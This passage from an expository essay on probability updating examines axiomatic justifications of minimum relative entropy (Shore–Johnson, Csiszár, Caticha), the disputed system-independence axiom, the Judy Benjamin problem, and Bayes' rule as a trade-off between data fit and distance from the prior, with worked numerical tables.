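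Conditioning in a single larger space can agree with maximum entropy for several announced means if the friend sometimes announces nothing. Suppose he says "the mean is 2.5" with probability 1/4, "the mean is 4.5" with probability 1/4, and otherwise says nothing. Conditioning can then agree with maximum entropy for both announcements, but only if silence lowers the probability of "1 or 6" from 0.33 to 0.26. Someone who minimises relative entropy would not change her probabilities after silence, because silence puts no constraint on them.

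## Axioms meant to single out relative entropy, 1980 to 2021

If conditioning in a larger space cannot justify minimum relative entropy updating, the method needs another justification. Its agreement with conditioning is not enough, because minimising the chi-squared or Hellinger distance also agrees with conditioning. John Shore and Rodney Johnson of the US Naval Research Laboratory proposed a justification based on axioms, first in the report *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy* and then in a journal paper of 1980. They listed properties that a method of updating should have, as Shannon had done for measures of uncertainty, and argued that only minimising relative entropy has them all.

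### Shore and Johnson's four axioms

The axioms share the idea that different ways of solving the same problem should give the same answer. They apply to constraints that fix averages.

Uniqueness requires the method to give a single answer. Total variation distance fails, because it can leave several posteriors tied.

Invariance requires that the answer not depend on how a person describes the possibilities. If she paints letters over the numbers on a die and rewrites the constraint to match, each face must get the same probability as before. For a continuous quantity, such as the chance θ that a loaded die lands odd, she must reach the same beliefs whether she works with θ or θ².

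Subset independence requires that updating the probabilities within one part of a set of possibilities give the same result whether that part is treated separately or together with the rest. Suppose she learns that "odd" has probability 0.9 and that, if the die landed odd, the expected face is 4. She can update all six probabilities together, or update only the conditional probabilities of the odd faces, starting from 1/3 each. Minimising relative entropy gives conditional probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 either way, and it leaves the even faces equally probable.

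Suppose an agent learns that a die in London has a mean of 4.5 and a die in Sydney a mean of 2.5. System independence requires that she get the same result whether she updates her probabilities for each die separately or updates the probabilities of all 36 pairs of faces.

The first three axioms restrict the method to minimising a sum with one term for each possibility. With a prior Q, the sum has the form Σ Q f(P/Q), as in the f-divergences. System independence then fixes f. Let the prior for the two dice be a product, and suppose that the separate updates multiply the probability of face i on the first die by r_i and that of face j on the second by s_j. Shore and Johnson took the axiom to mean that the joint posterior must also be a product, so the probability of the pair is multiplied by r_i s_j. If the constraints fix the averages of u_i on the first die and v_j on the second, Lagrange's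 method requires

f′(r_i s_j) = α + λ u_i + μ v_j.

The left side depends on a product of two ratios, and the right side is a sum of one term for each die. Among smooth functions, only the logarithm turns products into sums, so f′(t) = k log t + c. Integrating gives f(t) = k t log t plus a linear term. The linear term contributes the same amount for every P, and the other term gives k times relative entropy.

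### Two dice and a disputed axiom

The proof depends on the posterior for the two dice being a product. Karbelkar, in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle*, and Uffink, in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995), doubted that consistency requires this. Uffink concluded that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that the reasonable part of the requirements allows a whole class of rules.

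Suppose a person believes that two dice are fair and independent, and records only whether each lands odd. She then learns that each has probability 0.7 of landing odd, and nothing about any link between them. Different distances give her different joint probabilities:

| Result | Relative entropy | Chi-squared | Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both odd | 0.490 | 0.450 | 0.504 |
| Only the first odd | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.196 |
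| Only the second odd | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.196 |
| Both even | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.104 |
| Second odd, given first odd | 0.700 | 0.643 | 0.720 |

All three satisfy the constraints. With relative entropy, the dice stay independent. With the chi-squared distance, seeing the first die land odd lowers her probability that the second did, and with the Hellinger distance, it raises that probability. Shore and Johnson's reading of the axiom rules out both distances.

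On a weaker reading, the axiom applies only when she knows that the dice are independent. She then considers only joint distributions that are products, and the question is whether the best product combines the two separate answers. Caticha and Giffin prove that, with identical systems, this narrows the choice to a family with one parameter, η. The person minimises

[Σ P (P/Q)^η − 1] / (η(η + 1)).

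Every member of the family satisfies the weaker reading of the axiom, because when P and Q are both products, the sum is a product of one sum for each die, and she can optimise each separately. Relative entropy is the limit as η goes to 0. The chi-squared distance is η = 1, the Hellinger distance is η = −1/2, and relative entropy with its arguments reversed is the limit as η goes to −1. In the earlier example of a fair die updated to a mean of 4.5, these four distances gave probabilities of a six ranging from 0.310 to 0.392, and the weaker reading doesn't rule out any of them.

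With a uniform prior, the same family comes from maximising either Rényi or Tsallis entropy. Both depend on Σ p^q, where q = η + 1, and both become Shannon entropy in the limit as q goes to 1. For the same q, they rank distributions in the same order, so the choice between them makes no difference to updating.

Jizba and Korbel revived Uffink's criticism in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference* (2018), which appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2019. They trace Shore and Johnson's conclusion to a step where Shore and Johnson write the joint posterior as a product because the constraints contain no information about an interaction. Jizba and Korbel object that a lack of information about an interaction does not mean there is none. They call the missing assumption strong system independence and show that adding it to the other axioms leaves Shannon entropy as the only choice.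 *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026), which applies the wider family of entropies to networks, repeats this diagnosis.

They are right about the proof, but whether the whole family meets the original axiom depends on what the axiom says. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) states it without mentioning known independence, requiring that the probabilities for each system be the same whether a person infers them separately or reads them off a joint inference. The Hellinger distance fails this test. Take two dice with faces 0, 1 and 2, each with a uniform prior and a mean of 1.5. Using the Hellinger distance for one die alone gives its faces probabilities of 0.128, 0.243 and 0.628, while using it for both dice together gives each die 0.130, 0.240 and 0.630. Jizba and Korbel's derivation does not show this difference because it carries the Lagrange multipliers of the separate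 problems over to the joint one, where they generally change.

The discrepancy is small, but it means that a person's probabilities for one die depend on whether she is also thinking about another die. Minimizing relative entropy never has this effect, and neither does minimizing chi-squared distance, as long as none of the resulting joint probabilities would be negative.

### Other sets of axioms

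The physicist John Skilling published a related set of axioms in 1988. He asked how to rank distributions from worse to better, rather than what a method must satisfy. As Caticha and Giffin describe his strategy, if a general ranking exists, it must give the right answer in special cases where we already know the best distribution. Each case eliminates some candidate rankings, and enough cases leave only one. If the cases contradict each other, no general ranking exists. In one case, new information does not concern some subset of the possibilities, so the probabilities conditional on that subset should not change. In another, two systems believed to be independent should remain so unless there is evidence to the contrary.

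In 1990 the logician Jeff Paris and the mathematician Alena Vencovská proved a uniqueness theorem based on principles of common-sense reasoning, such as ignoring irrelevant information. The theorem concerns inference processes, which take a list of statements about a person's degrees of belief and choose one probability distribution that fits it. Maximum entropy is the only process that obeys all the principles. Paris (1998), in *Common sense and maximum entropy*, argues that a single principle suffices, and he describes the setting as "rather narrow". It concerns maximum entropy without a prior, so the result does not directly show how to revise a non-uniform prior.

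Csiszar's argument in *Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (1991) is more useful for the dispute about independence because it does not need two systems. He sets out the result in a later survey, *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008). An inference rule takes a prior and a set of distributions that meet some linear constraints, and returns one member of the set. Two basic axioms, regularity and locality, roughly require that the rule change nothing without a reason, vary smoothly, and handle unrelated parts of the possibilities separately. Any rule that obeys them minimises a sum with one term for each possibility. Two further axioms narrow the candidates in different ways.

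Weak scaling requires that a person who learns only the total probability of two possibilities keep the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If she thinks a five is twice as likely as a six, and learns that the two together have probability 0.6, she should give them 0.4 and 0.2. An updating rule satisfies weak scaling exactly when it minimises an f-divergence.

Transitivity requires that updating on one constraint and then on a stronger one that includes it give her the same result as updating on the stronger one directly. A rule satisfies this exactly when it minimises a Bregman distance, which measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent. Squared Euclidean distance is the simplest example.

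Relative entropy is the only measure in both classes, provided there are at least five possibilities, all with positive probability, as with a six-sided die. The theorem also explains why the chi-squared distance gave inconsistent results in stages and Euclidean distance did not preserve ratios.

Csiszár's two conditions also bear on the disputed product rule. Suppose the person with two dice first learns that the first die has probability 0.7 of landing odd. This is new information about a partition, so minimizing any f-divergence with strictly convex f agrees with Jeffrey's rule, and the four joint probabilities become 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. She then learns that the second die also has probability 0.7 of landing odd. Applying Jeffrey's rule again gives 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09, which is the product distribution and still satisfies the first constraint. Someone who uses the chi-squared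 distance therefore gets 0.49 for "both odd" if she learns about the dice one at a time, but 0.45 if she learns about them together.

Strong system independence therefore follows from preserving ratios and being able to update in stages, so it need not be an extra axiom. The argument also works for averages, since a constraint on one die does not change the conditional probabilities for the other. Critics of Shore and Johnson's proof are right that consistency between a joint and a separate calculation does not by itself yield relative entropy, but they can keep an alternative only by giving up one of Csiszár's conditions.

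Using the chi-squared distance means giving up the transitivity axiom. A person could still keep her results from depending on the order of the news by going back to her original prior each time and updating on everything she has learned so far. This policy is coherent, but her current probabilities are not enough to work out her next ones. She also needs her original prior and a complete list of constraints, both of which someone who conditions on events can forget. Transitivity is close to a requirement of rationality if a posterior is supposed to serve as the next prior, as Bayesians usually assume, and a great convenience if not.

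Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, derives relative entropy from an axiom much like transitivity. Toda assumes that the information gained when the probability of a proposition goes from p to q depends smoothly on both, does not depend on the steps between them, and stays the same if both are multiplied by the same number. The gain must then be a multiple of log(q/p), and a "maximally conservative" reasoner minimises its average. The derivation is short, but Toda weights the average by posterior probabilities without arguing for that choice. With prior weights the average would be −D(prior, posterior), which is never positive and becomes more negative as the posterior moves away, so minimising it would favour posteriors far from the prior.

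### Is the parameter a fact about the world?

Caticha and Giffin accepted in 2006 that the weaker reading leaves a family, and tried to fix η another way. They argue that η belongs to the system and not to the person reasoning about it, because people with the same prior and the same information must reach the same conclusion. A joint inference about a system on Earth and an independent one in a distant galaxy uses a single η, and it agrees with the separate inferences only if both systems have that η. Any other system that is independent of the distant one must share its η too, so η is the same everywhere. They conclude that its value is an empirical matter, settled by the success of statistical mechanics, which uses η = 0.

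Neither half of this argument is compelling. Dominiak and colleagues treat the distance as part of the person, like her prior, and Caticha and Giffin rule this out by requiring objectivity without deriving it. The appeal to physics is also weaker than it looks, because Jaynes's counting argument explains the success there without showing what to expect from a single throw.

Jizba and Korbel also appeal to physics, but to argue the opposite. In one of their examples, the distributions that best fit the sideways momentum of particles from very high-energy proton collisions have q between 1.05 and 1.10. They attribute this to the temperature, which varies from one collision to the next and so correlates the particles. In *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019), they generalise this by treating q as a description of the correlations in a system.

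The explanation seems to undercut the conclusion. A physicist who knows that the temperature varies can give each temperature a probability, use Shannon entropy for each one, and average the results. The correlation then comes from what she knows about collisions, and she doesn't need a different entropy. Likewise, someone who suspects that two dice came from the same faulty mould should include this in her joint prior.

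The parameter q would be a poor substitute for that knowledge. In the example with two dice at 0.7, the chi-squared distance (q = 2) made odd results on the two dice negatively correlated. If she learns instead that the first die has probability 0.7 of landing odd and the second 0.3, the same distance makes them positively correlated, and seeing the first land odd raises her probability for the second from 0.3 to 0.357. If the second has probability 0.5, there is no correlation. The sign depends on whether the news raised or lowered her probability for each die, whereas the sign of a correlation due to a shared mould would not.

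Their other example is a pair of quantum particles about which we know only the average result of one joint measurement, on a scale from −1 to 1. When that average is between about 0.41 and 0.5, maximising Shannon entropy predicts that the particles are entangled, although an unentangled state fits the data equally well. Setting q to 2 or more avoids this prediction. The prediction is an oddity of maximum entropy in quantum theory, but it does not test the independence axiom, because a joint measurement gives information about the pair. It shows that maximising Shannon entropy can violate a further requirement, not to infer entanglement unless the data require it.

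Somazzi and Garlaschelli (2023), in *Learn your entropy from informative data*, accept the wider family and seek a principled way to choose within it. In Korbel's summary, they propose that the data should determine the parameter, and that a uniform distribution, being completely uninformative, should give no information about it. This is sensible for fitting models to networks or markets. But it assumes that some value of the parameter is correct, and a person revising her beliefs about a single die has no data that could determine that value.

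In *Nonadditive entropy maximization is inconsistent with Bayesian updating* (2014), the biophysicist Steve Pressé argues that maximum entropy is a special case of Bayesian model inference and that maximising a non-additive entropy, such as Tsallis's, is incompatible with it. He and his colleagues had already argued that non-additive entropies introduce biases that the data do not support. Tsallis replied that their reading of the axioms may not suit strongly correlated systems.

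The chi-squared and Hellinger distances agree with conditioning for a single event, so the conflict must arise when a person combines several pieces of news, as with the two dice. The argument therefore gives people who already accept Bayesian updating a reason to reject every value of q except 1, but it does not give anyone else a reason to become a Bayesian.

Caticha's later work, *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021), recasts the axioms as criteria for designing an updating method. The method should apply universally, recognise the value of prior information, and recognise "the privileged role played by the notion of independence in science". Only the logarithmic relative entropy meets all three criteria.

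This position is more defensible than Shore and Johnson's because it does not present independence as a requirement of pure consistency. Scientists study one system at a time and assume that most of the universe does not matter to it. A method that created correlations whenever it processed information about two systems would make this much harder, as would one that changed the probabilities for a die according to which other dice were in the problem. These are good reasons to build independence into a general-purpose method, but they concern usefulness, and someone with a different purpose could reject them without contradicting herself.

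Given the axioms, the theorems prove that anyone who updates on averages by a single fixed rule must minimise relative entropy. They do not prove that anyone must have such a rule. Someone who learns an average from a friend can instead condition on the friend's announcement, using a larger probability space that includes it. The case for a fixed rule is strongest when she has no idea how the information reached her, because then she has nothing else to condition on.

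## The Judy Benjamin problem, 1981 to 2020

The best-known test of minimum relative entropy updating is the Judy Benjamin problem, whose main character van Fraassen took from the 1980 film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is a soldier in the Blue Army, lost with her patrol during war games. The area is divided into Blue and Red territory, each with a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she gives each of the four areas probability 1/4. She reaches her own headquarters by radio. The duty officer says he doesn't know whether she has strayed into Red territory, but that if she has, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red Headquarters area. Then the radio fails, and she knows almost nothing about how he arrived at that number. The problem is to determine how probable she should now think it is that she is in Blue territory.

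Grove and Halpern report in *Probability Update* (1997) that van Fraassen put the question to many seminars and conference audiences, who overwhelmingly answered that the probability of Judy being in Blue territory should stay at 1/2. The officer spoke only about where she would be if she were in Red territory. So it seems that Judy should only redivide Red's half, giving 3/8 to the Headquarters area and 1/8 to the Second Company area. If she minimises relative entropy instead, the probability of Blue rises to 0.533.

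### Why Blue rises

Van Fraassen treated Blue territory as one possibility with prior 1/2, since the officer's remark was not about its subdivisions. To express the conditional probability as an average, he scored the Red Second Company area 0, the Red Headquarters area 1 and Blue 3/4. The mean score is 3/4 exactly when the Red Headquarters area is three times as probable as the Red Second Company area, whatever the probability of Blue.

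The exponential formula multiplies each prior probability by x raised to the power of the score, where x is e^λ. The posterior probabilities of Red Second, Red Headquarters and Blue are therefore in the proportions

1 : x : 2x^(3/4).

The officer's figure requires x = 3, which makes the last term about 4.559. Dividing each term by the total, 8.559, gives 0.117, 0.351 and 0.533 (van Fraassen printed the last as 0.532).

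The split used earlier to derive Jeffrey's rule explains the result better. Let b be the posterior probability of Blue, and let K be the relative entropy of the new proportions within Red from the old ones. For a stated figure of 3/4,

K = 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5 ≈ 0.131.

The total relative entropy is b log 2b + (1 − b) log 2(1 − b) + (1 − b)K. Changing the probabilities inside Red adds K weighted by the probability of being in Red, so Judy can reduce the total by lowering that probability. The minimum is at b = 1/(1 + e^(−K)). Because K is positive unless the officer's figure is 1/2, any other figure raises the probability of Blue. It reaches 0.578 if he says 7/8 and approaches 2/3 as his figure approaches 1. Similarly, someone told that the chance of a five is 1/2 if a fair die landed odd will lower her probability for "odd" from 0.5 to 0.485.

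Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being in the enemy's headquarters area made Judy indulge in "wishful thinking". That explanation fits a report of 3/4, but her probability for Blue rises just as much if the officer says 1/4, which makes the enemy's headquarters less likely. Grove and Halpern raise a more serious difficulty. If Judy knows beforehand that the officer will give some figure other than 1/2, she knows that she is about to raise her probability for Blue, so it seems she should have raised it already. The rise violates the averaging requirement behind Friedman and Shimony's theorem, since her current probability for Blue, 1/2, cannot be the average of numbers that are all greater than 1/2.

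### Williams's reply

Williams wrote to van Fraassen about the limit of 2/3, and van Fraassen added Williams's point to the paper in a footnote. If the officer's figure is 1, he has told Judy that she is not in the Red Second Company area, and she can condition on that. The three remaining areas then have probability 1/3 each, so Blue has 2/3, the value that relative entropy approaches as the figure approaches 1. Someone who answers 1/2 whatever the figure therefore disagrees with conditioning when the figure is 1. If they make an exception for a figure of exactly 1, their probability for Blue jumps from 1/2 to 2/3 when the officer goes from almost certain to certain.

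Van Fraassen thought this might begin to provide the justification the method needed. In later work he treated it as a refutation of the intuitive answer. Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compared the case where the figure is 1 with a puzzle in which a woman is woken once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and must say how probable heads is. He too concluded that Red should lose probability, but he retracted the analysis in a later paper with J. L. Ferreira.

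A second argument against the intuitive rule doesn't rely on continuity. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, imagines that headquarters have ruled out the Red Second Company area and nothing else. The officer could report this by saying that if Judy is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area, or that if she is not in the Red Headquarters area, she is certainly in Blue territory. Someone who never changes the probability of the "if" clause will give Blue 1/2 after the first remark and 3/4 after the second. Yet an officer who habitually used the first form would make his remark in the same circumstances as one who habitually used the second.

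These arguments refute the rule that the "if" clause always keeps its probability, but they do not establish 0.533. A rule can be continuous and agree with conditioning at the extremes while leaving Blue at 1/2 for a figure of 3/4. Under the averaging requirement, if the officer always reports such a figure and nothing more, and Blue rises to 2/3 when he says 0 or 1, then Blue must fall below 1/2 for some figures in between. Maximum relative entropy agrees with conditioning at both extremes but never puts Blue below 1/2.

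A conditional probability of 1 may not always mean that someone has ruled out an area. In *Learning as Hypothesis Testing*, Vandenburgh considers a person who learns that if a fair die landed odd, it certainly landed on three. Minimising relative entropy gives 2, 3, 4 and 6 a probability of 1/4 each, and he objects that no six-sided die could produce this distribution. That is a good objection if the person has learned how the die is made. A die whose odd faces all carry a three lands on three half the time, so the probability of odd should stay at 1/2. But the same sentence could mean that a friend has looked at the throw and ruled out a one and a five. Then 1/4 each is correct, the probability of odd should fall to 1/4, and the die can be ordinary.

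### Other distances

Van Fraassen, Hughes and Harman (1986), in *A problem for relative information minimizers, continued*, gave up the requirement that the probability of Blue stay at 1/2. They listed principles for an updating rule, the first being that it agree with conditioning when the reported conditional probability is 0 or 1. They also presented two other distances that lead to Jeffrey's rule and seem just as cautious as relative entropy, but give different answers for Judy.

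Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, show that the choice is much wider. They derive formulas for several f-divergences, which give the following probabilities for Blue:

| Distance | Officer says 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.662 | 0.667 |
| Relative entropy | 0.533 | 0.578 | 0.654 | 0.667 |
| Hellinger | 0.517 | 0.546 | 0.625 | 0.667 |
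| Reversed relative entropy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | none |

All four belong to the one-parameter family that remained when Caticha and Giffin weakened the independence axiom. Only the reversed relative entropy keeps the probability of Blue at 1/2. It gives no answer when the reported conditional probability is exactly 1, because it is then infinite for every candidate distribution.

In a 2009 talk, Douven and Romeijn worried that each of these rules changes the probability of Red, and that nobody has a principled ground for choosing between them. Csiszár's theorem partly answers the second worry, since it favours relative entropy for anyone who wants updating in stages to match updating all at once. It doesn't answer the first, because it assumes that Judy already has the right constraint, while people who answer 1/2 think she has also learned that the message is irrelevant to Red.

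### Conditioning on what headquarters believe

Grove and Halpern take the officer to be truthfully reporting the probabilities that headquarters hold, rather than instructing Judy about her own beliefs. If his remark were a statement about her probabilities, it would be false when he made it, because she gives the Red Headquarters area probability 1/2 given Red. On their reading, the report is an event, and Judy can condition on it in a larger space, where each possibility is a distribution that headquarters might have over the four areas.

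Judy needs a prior over the distributions headquarters might hold, and Grove and Halpern give her a uniform one. They also assume that she trusts headquarters, meaning that her own probability for each area is the average of the probabilities she thinks headquarters might give it. Before the message, this gives her 1/4 for each area, as in the story. The probability that headquarters put Blue below p is p²(3 − 2p), which has a mean of 1/2. Under the uniform prior, how headquarters divide probability between Blue and Red is independent of how they divide it within Red. So when they tell Judy how they divide it within Red, she learns nothing about Blue, and her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever figure they give. This includes a figure of 1, which Grove and Halpern interpret as "within some small margin of 1", on the ground that nobody announces a probability to infinitely many decimal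 places.

Grove and Halpern acknowledge that they assume a lot. The officer must be someone who would always have sent a message of this form, and a uniform distribution over probabilities depends on how one describes them, as with the chance that a loaded die lands odd. However, the answer depends less on uniformity than on independence. Judy could instead give a uniform prior to three numbers: the probability of Red, the probability of the Headquarters area given Red, and the probability of the Headquarters area given Blue. Headquarters would then hold extreme opinions about Red much more often, but the numbers would be independent by construction and the probability of Blue would still stay at 1/2. The important assumption is that whatever makes headquarters favour one part of Red has no bearing on whether she is in Red. Grove and Halpern find it "extremely intuitive", but it fails whenever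 headquarters got their figure by searching part of the area.

McCutcheon objects that their prior is unrealistic. It makes headquarters over 390 times as likely to assign Blue a probability between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001, although an officer with good evidence that the patrol was in Red territory would assign Blue a probability near zero. When the officer's figure is 1, their result also depends on how Judy reads the margin. Conditioning with their prior gives Blue 2/3 if she takes him to mean that the Red Second Company area has a probability below some tiny number, but 1/2 if she takes him to mean that the area's share of Red's probability is below that number. When Red is already improbable, a tiny share of it is a much stricter condition than a tiny probability, so the second reading excludes more of the cases in which headquarters favour Blue.

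To see what a more realistic prior would give, McCutcheon simulated how headquarters' probabilities might change as evidence arrives. He modelled the four areas as equally skilled poker players who start with $250 each. A player's share of the money is the probability of that area, and going broke means headquarters have ruled that area out. McCutcheon stopped the games at random hands and averaged Blue's share over the cases where the Red money was split about three to one and Blue was still in the game. With games of up to 75,000 hands, the average was about 0.527, close to the relative entropy answer. With up to 250,000 hands, it was about 0.492. When a Red player had gone broke, the averages were 0.664 and 0.653, just under the 2/3 that conditioning gives. McCutcheon attributes the shortfall to a kind of regression to the mean. A large area is harder to rule out than a small one, so its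 survival is less surprising and raises its probability by a smaller proportion.

He concludes that the problem has no canonical solution, because the answer depends on how much evidence Judy expects headquarters to have. This seems right, and it undermines any attempt to treat 0.527 as support for relative entropy, because the agreement depends on the length of the game.

### Keeping the probability of Red fixed

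Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule can handle the case after all. Judy takes Red Headquarters, Red Second and Blue as the cells of a partition and gives them probabilities 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. The rule needs all three numbers as inputs, but the officer supplied only the ratio of the first two. Douven and Romeijn determine the numbers by requiring that her probability for Red stay the same. According to McCutcheon, Jon Williamson objected that this begs the question, and Douven and Romeijn replied that a person who merely registers an intuition cannot beg the question.

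The reply is fair, but an intuition about one case doesn't yield a rule for others. Douven and Romeijn's own examples show that learning a conditional should sometimes change the probability of its "if" clause and sometimes leave it alone. Sarah and her sister plan to have drinks at a hotel, and Sarah learns that they can't if it rains, because a wedding party has booked the indoor area. She should not change her probability for rain. But someone who is confident that Henry is no murderer, and who learns that if Henry robbed the jeweller he also shot him, should think the robbery less likely. Douven and Romeijn suggest that the right distance measure depends on how entrenched each of the person's beliefs is, and they recommend the Hellinger distance for some cases.

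Eva and colleagues want to use a single distance for every case, and they argue for the reversed one on grounds of accuracy. They say that, among the posteriors that fit the constraint, Judy should choose the one she expects to be least inaccurate, judging by her prior. If she measures inaccuracy by minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, she will minimise D(prior, posterior). They prove that no other f-divergence can be derived in this way from a scoring rule under which each person expects her own probabilities to be the most accurate. Their argument supports the answer of 1/2 without appealing to intuitions about Judy.

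But the reversed distance gives no answer in the simplest kind of learning, such as when Judy learns that she is not in the Red Second Company area. Eva and colleagues state that every f-divergence, including the reversed one, agrees with conditioning in this case, but the reversed one does not. They have to use conditioning as a separate rule there, and the probability of Blue then jumps exactly as Williams's reply described.

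They also accept that the probability of the "if" clause should sometimes change. Their example is a scientist, Lena, who strongly expects an experimental result. She thinks one of her hypotheses makes the result unlikely, then learns that she miscalculated and the hypothesis makes it likely. She should become more confident in the hypothesis. If she had strongly expected the result not to occur, she should become less confident. They use the prior probability of the result to determine whether the probability of the "if" clause rises, falls or stays the same, and add this as an extra constraint before minimising.

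The results depend mostly on the extra constraint. Eva and colleagues prove that every f-divergence gives the same answer when Judy adds the condition that the probability of Red stays at 1/2, so their choice of the reversed relative entropy no longer matters. In Lena's case, the extra constraint requires only that her probability for the hypothesis be higher than before. The reversed relative entropy is lowest when that probability doesn't change, which the constraint rules out. There is therefore no minimum, as with the news that a six had a probability greater than 0.2, and the method doesn't determine how confident Lena should become.

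McNamara (2024) treats the conditional as something Judy can learn directly, and argues that ordinary Bayesian rules give the right answer, given an account of conditionals inspired by one van Fraassen published in 1976. In van Fraassen's model, each possibility is an endless sequence of areas drawn at random according to Judy's prior, and she is in the first one. "If she is in Red, she is in Headquarters" is true of a sequence when its first Red area is the Headquarters area. This has probability 1/2 whether she is in Red or in Blue, so the conditional is independent of Red. Raising its probability to 3/4 by Jeffrey's rule gives 3/8 for Red Headquarters, 1/8 for the rest of Red and 1/2 for Blue.

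This is another larger space in which the message becomes an event, and the intuitive answer follows without any assumption about headquarters' state of mind. However, the independence is built into the way the sequences are drawn. McNamara and Zhang, in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, Rational Updating*, defend a related rule with a betting argument, and they too say it gives the intuitive judgements only under natural background assumptions.

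### What the officer might have known

The background assumptions matter because headquarters could have arrived at 3/4 in many ways. Here are three, with the probabilities Judy would have if she knew the whole story and conditioned on it.

| What headquarters know | Red Second | Red Headquarters | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road leads from the border to the Red Headquarters area, and three in four patrols that stray into Red end up there | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
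| A lookout in the Red Second area, who would spot a patrol there two times in three, has seen nothing | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| An alarm has sounded, which is three times as likely if the patrol is in the Red Headquarters area as if it is anywhere else | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The officer could truthfully send the same message in all three cases. In each, headquarters' evidence is three times as probable if Judy is in the Red Headquarters area as it is if she is in the Red Second Company area. The cases differ in how probable the evidence is if she is in Blue. If that probability is r, on a scale where it is 1 for Red Second Company and 3 for Red Headquarters, then Blue's posterior probability is r/(2 + r). For the lookout r is 3, and for the alarm it is 1. The intuitive answer corresponds to r = 2, midway between the values for the two Red areas, and the relative entropy answer to r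 = 3^(3/4), or about 2.28. The message doesn't include r, and without it no method can work out the probability of Blue from the evidence.

There is a scenario, though a strange one, in which relative entropy gives the right answer. Suppose headquarters drop a thousand patrols at random, and the officer reports that exactly three quarters of those that landed in Red are in the Headquarters area. A split this uneven is more likely if fewer patrols landed in Red, so Judy should expect about 533 of them to be in Blue, and if hers is one of the thousand, she should give Blue 0.533. This is the same result as for long runs of dice rolls. The inference is sound for a report about a thousand patrols, but the officer's actual report was about only one.

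Vasudevan's *Entropy and Insufficient Reason* (2020) offers another justification for the rise in Blue's probability. Eva and colleagues describe it as assuming that the informant's report leaves out nothing relevant. Judy can hardly be confident of this, since the radio failed while she was talking to the officer. Even if she were, the assumption could just as easily support leaving the probability at 1/2, because an officer who reported everything relevant would have mentioned any evidence for Blue over Red.

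If the message leaves r open, one response is to leave the probability of Blue open too. Huisman (2014), in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, argues that the rational response to such messages is a family of posteriors, and he extends this to every case usually handled by minimising relative entropy. The size of the family depends on what Judy is willing to assume. If she assumes only that the evidence is no more probable in Blue than in the likelier Red area, and no less probable than in the less likely one, then r lies between 1 and 3 and the probability of Blue lies between 1/3 and 3/5. It seems odd that a remark which nearly everyone considers irrelevant to Blue should replace her definite probability of 1/2 with such a wide range.

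Huisman is right that the message determines no single posterior, but Judy also knows something about how officers talk and what headquarters are likely to know. She can use this to weigh the different stories and average the results, which is ordinary conditioning with a rough prior over stories. Many people hear "if you have strayed into Red, you are probably in their Headquarters area" as a remark about the terrain, like the road, and for them 1/2 is a sensible answer. Someone who knew that headquarters had lookouts would be right to give a higher probability.

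The case therefore refutes the claim that a person who hears a conditional probability should always adopt the closest distribution that fits it. If the officer always reports a figure of this kind, no account of what he knows can make that policy right for every figure he might give, because the probability of Blue would rise whatever he said. The case does not refute the more modest claim that relative entropy is the right distance to minimise once Judy has put everything she has learned into the constraints. If she decides that the message has no bearing on Red, she can add that as a constraint, and minimising relative entropy then gives the intuitive answer. If she knows about the lookout, she can add that Blue has probability 0.6. In both cases she has to settle the disputed number herself before minimising, whereas defenders of the method had hoped it would determine that number.

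## Bayes' rule as a balance between fitting data and staying near the prior, 1988 to 2026

Judy Benjamin has to turn a remark into a constraint before she can minimise relative entropy, but a statistician with data and a list of hypotheses needs no constraint. The statistician can give each candidate posterior one penalty for fitting the data badly and another for moving away from the prior. Bayes' rule gives the candidate with the lowest total penalty. The economist Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, offered this as a new reason to use the rule. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, trace the mathematics to work from 1975 by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan. Statisticians now often use the same approach to justify posteriors that Bayes' rule does not give.

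### The two penalties

Let Q(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and let L(h) be its likelihood, the probability that h gives to the observed data. The total penalty for a candidate posterior P is

F(P) = D(P, Q) − Σ P(h) log L(h).

The first term measures the distance from the prior. The second is large when P favours hypotheses that made the data improbable. Written as one sum, they are

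F(P) = Σ P(h) log [P(h) / (Q(h) L(h))].

Let m = Σ Q(h) L(h), the probability of the data under the prior, and let B(h) = Q(h) L(h)/m, the Bayesian posterior. Then

F(P) = D(P, B) − log m.

Only D(P, B) depends on P, so B is the only minimum.

Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, with prior probability 1/2 each, and ten tosses give eight heads. The data are 6.87 times as probable if the coin is weighted, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is weighted to 0.873.

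| Probability of "weighted" | Distance from prior | Misfit to data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.968 | 5.968 |
| 0.873 | 0.312 | 5.249 | 5.561 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 5.004 | 5.697 |

Keeping the prior costs too much in misfit, and becoming certain costs too much in distance.

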